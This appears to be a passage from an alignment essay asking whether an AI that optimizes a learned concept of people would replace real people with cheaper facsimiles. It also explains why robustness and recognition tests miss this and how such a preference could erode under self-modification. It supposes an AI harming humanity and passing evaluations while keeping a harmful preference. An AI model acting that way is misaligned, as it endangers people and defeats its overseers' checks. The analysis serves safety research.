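Suppose an AI does choose outcomes by their score on a learned concept of people. If it maximizes, people are safe from replacement only if every facsimile f that it could build satisfies

s(f) < s(real people)

If it looks for the least costly thing above a threshold t, the condition is stricter:

s(f) < t ≤ s(real people)

If the AI only needs a score above a threshold, a facsimile that scores a little below real people is still a danger, because the AI will prefer it as long as it passes the threshold and takes fewer resources than real people.

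Robust accuracy, the usual measure for image classifiers, tests neither condition. It covers only small changes to ordinary examples, but an AI could build things that are nothing like a slightly altered person. Training against small changes has wider benefits, as Engstrom's recognizable features showed, so progress on robust accuracy slightly weakens the prediction that an AI would want something unrecognizable. Salvatore's searches from random noise are a reason not to expect too much from this progress. The prediction would be weakened more if strong searches from many starting points, using attacks designed for the model in question, kept ending at recognizable people. Nobody has reported such a result, even for small photographs.

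That result would offer little protection against facsimiles that look and act like people. Learning the concept would require both examples that look right but contain no person and examples in which someone has changed a person against their will. The people labelling these examples would also have to avoid being fooled.

Making an AI better at recognizing facsimiles of people would not help if it did not prefer real people to facsimiles. It might even help the AI produce facsimiles with fewer resources, by showing it which details of a person its preference did not require. A company that tested only recognition, for example by asking a model whether a simulated crowd contained real people, could get perfect answers from a system that would still choose to replace real people with facsimiles.

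The preference would also have to survive changes to the AI. Image classifiers do not revise their own goals, and researchers usually freeze a network before they search for its highest-scoring input. An AI that reconciled its drives, adopted new concepts or designed its successor could start with a preference for actual people and then lose it. If Turner is right, the AI would try to prevent this, because losing the preference would be bad for the people it cared about. That depends on whether the AI cared enough about people at the time and could predict how the change would affect them.
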